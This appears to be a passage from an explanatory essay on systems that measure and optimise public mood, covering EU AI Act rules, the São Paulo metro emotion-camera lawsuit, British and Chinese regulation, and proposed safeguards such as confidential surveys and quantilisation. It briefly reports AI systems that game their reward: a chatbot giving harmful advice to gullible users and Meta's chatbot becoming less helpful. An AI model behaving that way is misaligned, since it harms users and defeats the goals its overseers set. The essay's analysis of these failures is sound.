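Organisations that use emotion recognition must now inform the people exposed to it, whether the software analyses them live or from recordings. Fines for failing to do so can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The notice can be a sign near the camera or a recognised icon. Organisations don't have to explain why they are using the software, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that giving notice does not make an otherwise illegal use lawful.

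A passenger who sees such a sign learns that software is reading faces, but not that the station manager has a happiness target. The duty doesn't give passengers another entrance either. The sign may change the expressions the camera reads, so accuracy measured before it went up may not last, though that isn't a good reason to keep the camera secret.

### Harmful manipulation

The Act's ban on manipulation is the rule most relevant to a mood loop's actions. It covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban doesn't depend on biometric data, so it could apply to a feed or a chatbot.

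Facebook's 2014 experiment would probably not have met this test, because it changed users' wording only slightly. The council that secretly hides posts about dangerous wiring is a stronger case. Tenants who don't know about the fault can't press for repairs, and a fire could kill them. But someone would still have to show that the council used a banned technique, that it changed what the tenants did, and that significant harm was likely. A small loss of wellbeing spread across a million people would be hard to fit into this definition.

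A related ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. Gullibility alone isn't covered, although the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained gave harmful advice to simulated users who seemed gullible.

The Act also bans some social scoring, where a score for people or groups leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated setting. This might protect a district that lost its library because its residents wrote gloomy posts, but it wouldn't prevent the city from trying to raise the district's score. The Act excludes systems used only for national security, so none of these bans applies to them.

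### The São Paulo metro case

In 2018 ViaQuatro, the company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed doors with advertising screens and cameras. The supplier told METRO Magazine that the system counted the people in front of the doors and estimated their age, gender and emotions, including happiness and dissatisfaction. Advertisers could then see how passengers reacted.

The consumer group Idec sued ViaQuatro to make it stop collecting the data, ask passengers for consent and pay at least 100 million reais in damages, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022). ViaQuatro replied that it detected faces without recognising anyone. IRIS's *Public Civil Action IDEC vs. ViaQuatro* (2019) reports that the company said it deleted individual data immediately and kept only anonymous statistics, which it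 said were not personal data.

Almost anyone who runs a camera-based mood index could make this argument, because an index needs only the average. The court rejected the argument, required passengers' consent and ordered the company to stop. Idec reported that an appeal court upheld the ruling in May 2023 and raised the payment fivefold to 500,000 reais (about $100,000), a two-hundredth of what Idec had asked for.

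The argument might also fail under the AI Act, because the Act's definition of biometric data, unlike the one in the EU's data protection law, doesn't require that the data can identify someone. The remedy in São Paulo, which required consent, was stricter than the EU's duty to inform. Access Now, a digital rights group, estimated that the remedy protected around 350,000 passers-by. A company can hardly ask each of them for consent before the camera captures them, so requiring consent may come close to banning this kind of sensor in practice.

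### British warnings and Chinese chatbot rules

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's ban. In October 2022 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned that emotion-analysis technology was immature and could discriminate. It had not yet seen any that met data protection requirements, and it threatened to investigate organisations that acted irresponsibly. Such a warning does little to deter trials that outsiders don't know about. Network Rail began its camera trials the same year, but the possible use of emotion data became public only in 2024.

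China's newest rules cover chatbots and other AI services that simulate human personality and communication in sustained emotional interactions. Five government departments published them in April 2026, to take effect on 15 July, because of risks such as emotional dependency and the exploitation of vulnerable users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules forbid these services from generating content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional responses, as Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports.

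The draft that regulators released in December 2025 included a duty for companies to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if someone showed extreme emotion or signs of addiction. This is nearly the opposite of the EU's ban, because it makes companies detect users' emotions and act on what they find. The duty could get help to a suicidal user. It could also give a company a reason to make conversations look calmer, if the regulator judged the company by how many extreme emotions its software recorded.

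The rules cover companies' dealings with individual users. They don't limit how officials monitor public opinion or run campaigns against pessimistic posts.

### How the rules fit the loop

| Rule | Limits on the sensor | Limits on the action | Limits on a mood target |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban at work and in education | Bans most biometric emotion reading | None | None |
| EU high-risk rules | Will require accuracy and good data | Will require human oversight | None |
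| EU duty to inform | Requires notice | None | None |
| EU manipulation ban | None | Bans some harmful influence | None |
| EU social scoring ban | None | Bans some unfair treatment | None |
| São Paulo ruling | Requires consent | None | None |
| British regulator's warning | Discourages immature technology | None | None |
| Chinese chatbot rules | The draft required emotion assessment | Restrict harmful replies | None |

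A law against the last column would be hard to write. A ban on trying to improve a population's mood would cover parks and shorter hospital queues, and a ban on numerical targets would cover harmless ones too. A more practical law could require any public body that pursues a mood target to use specific safeguards. Nobody seems to have tested the safeguards below on a working mood loop, so the evidence for them comes from related settings.

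### A confidential survey, separate from the index

A city can check whether its index reflects how people feel by confidentially asking a random sample of residents, as long as nobody's pay or budget depends on the answers. Filippas and colleagues' study of an online labour market provides good evidence for this condition. Private feedback there revealed that public ratings were inflated, but stopped doing so once the private feedback also had consequences.

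The main cost is the number of people needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change between two surveys, a city needs roughly

n = 2 × (2.8 × SD ÷ change)²

people in each. If answers on a 0-to-10 scale have a standard deviation (SD) of 2, detecting a change of 0.1 points takes about 6,300 people per survey. Detecting a change of 0.02 takes about 157,000.

If 20,000 people in a city of a million each lost a full point of life satisfaction, the city's average would fall by 0.02. A survey that sampled only those 20,000 could detect their loss with about 63 people each time. So the city should survey the people its system treats differently, but this requires a record of who they are, which is a risk to their privacy.

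The survey would also fail if unhappy people stopped answering it or didn't believe it was confidential. In a repressive country, list experiments could help with the second problem, but they need even larger samples.

### An untouched comparison group

Without a comparison group, a city can't tell whether its actions or better weather improved people's mood. The Delft project had this problem during the pandemic. The experiments on leaving Facebook and Instagram could detect small effects because they used randomly chosen comparison groups.

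A city often has too few places to compare. Suppose it has four service centres and makes a change at two of them, chosen at random. There are six ways to choose two centres out of four, so even a useless change has a one-in-six chance of being made at the two that were going to improve most anyway. With 12 centres, there are 924 ways to choose six, so the chance falls to one in 924.

The city must also measure the right outcome. If it trains clerks at half its centres to get customers to smile, a comparison based on smiles may correctly show that customers smiled more, but only the confidential survey can show whether they felt better. Spillovers are harder to prevent, because people in the comparison group read posts by people outside it. Some residents also have to wait for a change that might have helped them, which is hard to defend if the change is a repair to dangerous wiring.

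### Several measures that must agree

An action can improve one measure and worsen another. Twitter's ranked feed, for example, made readers both happier and angrier. A city could therefore require that several measures improve, or at least that none get worse, before it keeps an action.

Averaging the measures would be a much weaker safeguard. In the budget example where the index rose by 6 and wellbeing fell by 0.5, their average rose by 2.75, so the result would still have been a success for a system that maximised the average. Meta's chatbot likewise became less helpful even though helpfulness was part of its reward.

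Requiring measures to agree means rejecting some good actions. If three independent measures each have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, all three will detect it only 51% of the time.

The measures also need to come from different sources, unlike the indicators in the Human Flourishing Geographic Index, which all came from the same tweets. A survey, a count of complaints and an electrician's report are less likely to share an error. But officials whose jobs depend on all three have a reason to manipulate each of them.

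### Limits on how hard to push

The lower setting in Meta's experiment with hearts suggests that weaker optimisation does less damage. A city could optimise more weakly by giving mood a small weight in its decisions, or by setting a modest target and ignoring any rise above it.

*Embedded Agency* describes another method, Jessica Taylor's quantilisation, in which software chooses at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the actions that people ordinarily take. If one ordinary action in 1,000 is a harmful trick, the software will choose it at most one time in 100. A system that maximised the score would choose the trick every time if it scored highest.

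This safeguard lowers the average score, partly because the city misses some real improvements. It also protects less with repeated use. If software chose an action every day, with a 1% risk of picking the harmful trick each time, the city would have a 97% chance of using the trick at least once in a year. Some settings, like those that Williams and colleagues tested, may have no safe level of optimisation, so a city would need its survey results early enough to stop.

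### Acting on causes

The council could forbid its system from deleting posts, reranking feeds or telling anyone to smile, and allow only actions that address what people are unhappy about. It could test each action by asking whether it would be worth taking even if the index couldn't detect its effects. This test would allow rewiring the tower blocks but not hiding the tenants' complaints.

There is little evidence for this safeguard beyond Geray's account of Dubai agencies that acted on customers' comments. The evidence for acting on expression is no better, since Facebook's 2014 experiment measured only the words in users' posts.

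Real repairs are usually slower and more expensive than changes to a feed, so they may not suit an official who will leave office in a year. Officials can also disagree about the cause. China's internet regulator evidently treats gloomy influencers as a cause of pessimism, so it could claim that deleting their posts passes the test. Sometimes a post really is the cause, as when someone falsely reports a fire. The council would need an outsider, such as a court or an ombudsman, to decide such cases.

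### Publication and the right to refuse

A city could publish the formula and target for its sentiment index, every change of classifier, and the actions it took to raise the score. Residents could then see whether a record score came after a new clinic opened or after a software update. These details might have explained why the lowest camera ratings at Dubai's four centres were so similar.

Publishing the formula also makes it easier to exploit, as MIT's students did with their printed smiles. But keeping it secret wouldn't protect it for long, because people and software can learn by trial and error what raises a score.

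A right to refuse protects people who don't want a machine to judge their mood, but it can distort the index. Suppose 600 of 1,000 residents are content and 400 are discontented. If 10% of the content residents and 40% of the discontented ones opt out, 540 content and 240 discontented people remain. The index rises from 60% to 69% even though nobody feels better. The city should therefore publish the refusal rate next to the index and compare both with the survey.

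Refusal also has to be a realistic option. A customer can ignore Dubai's feedback buttons, but the teacher whose employer analysed her face had to weigh refusing against the risk to her job. A tenant can't easily avoid a camera in the only lobby of her building. Where refusal is this hard, it is safer to follow the EU's workplace rule and not install the sensor.
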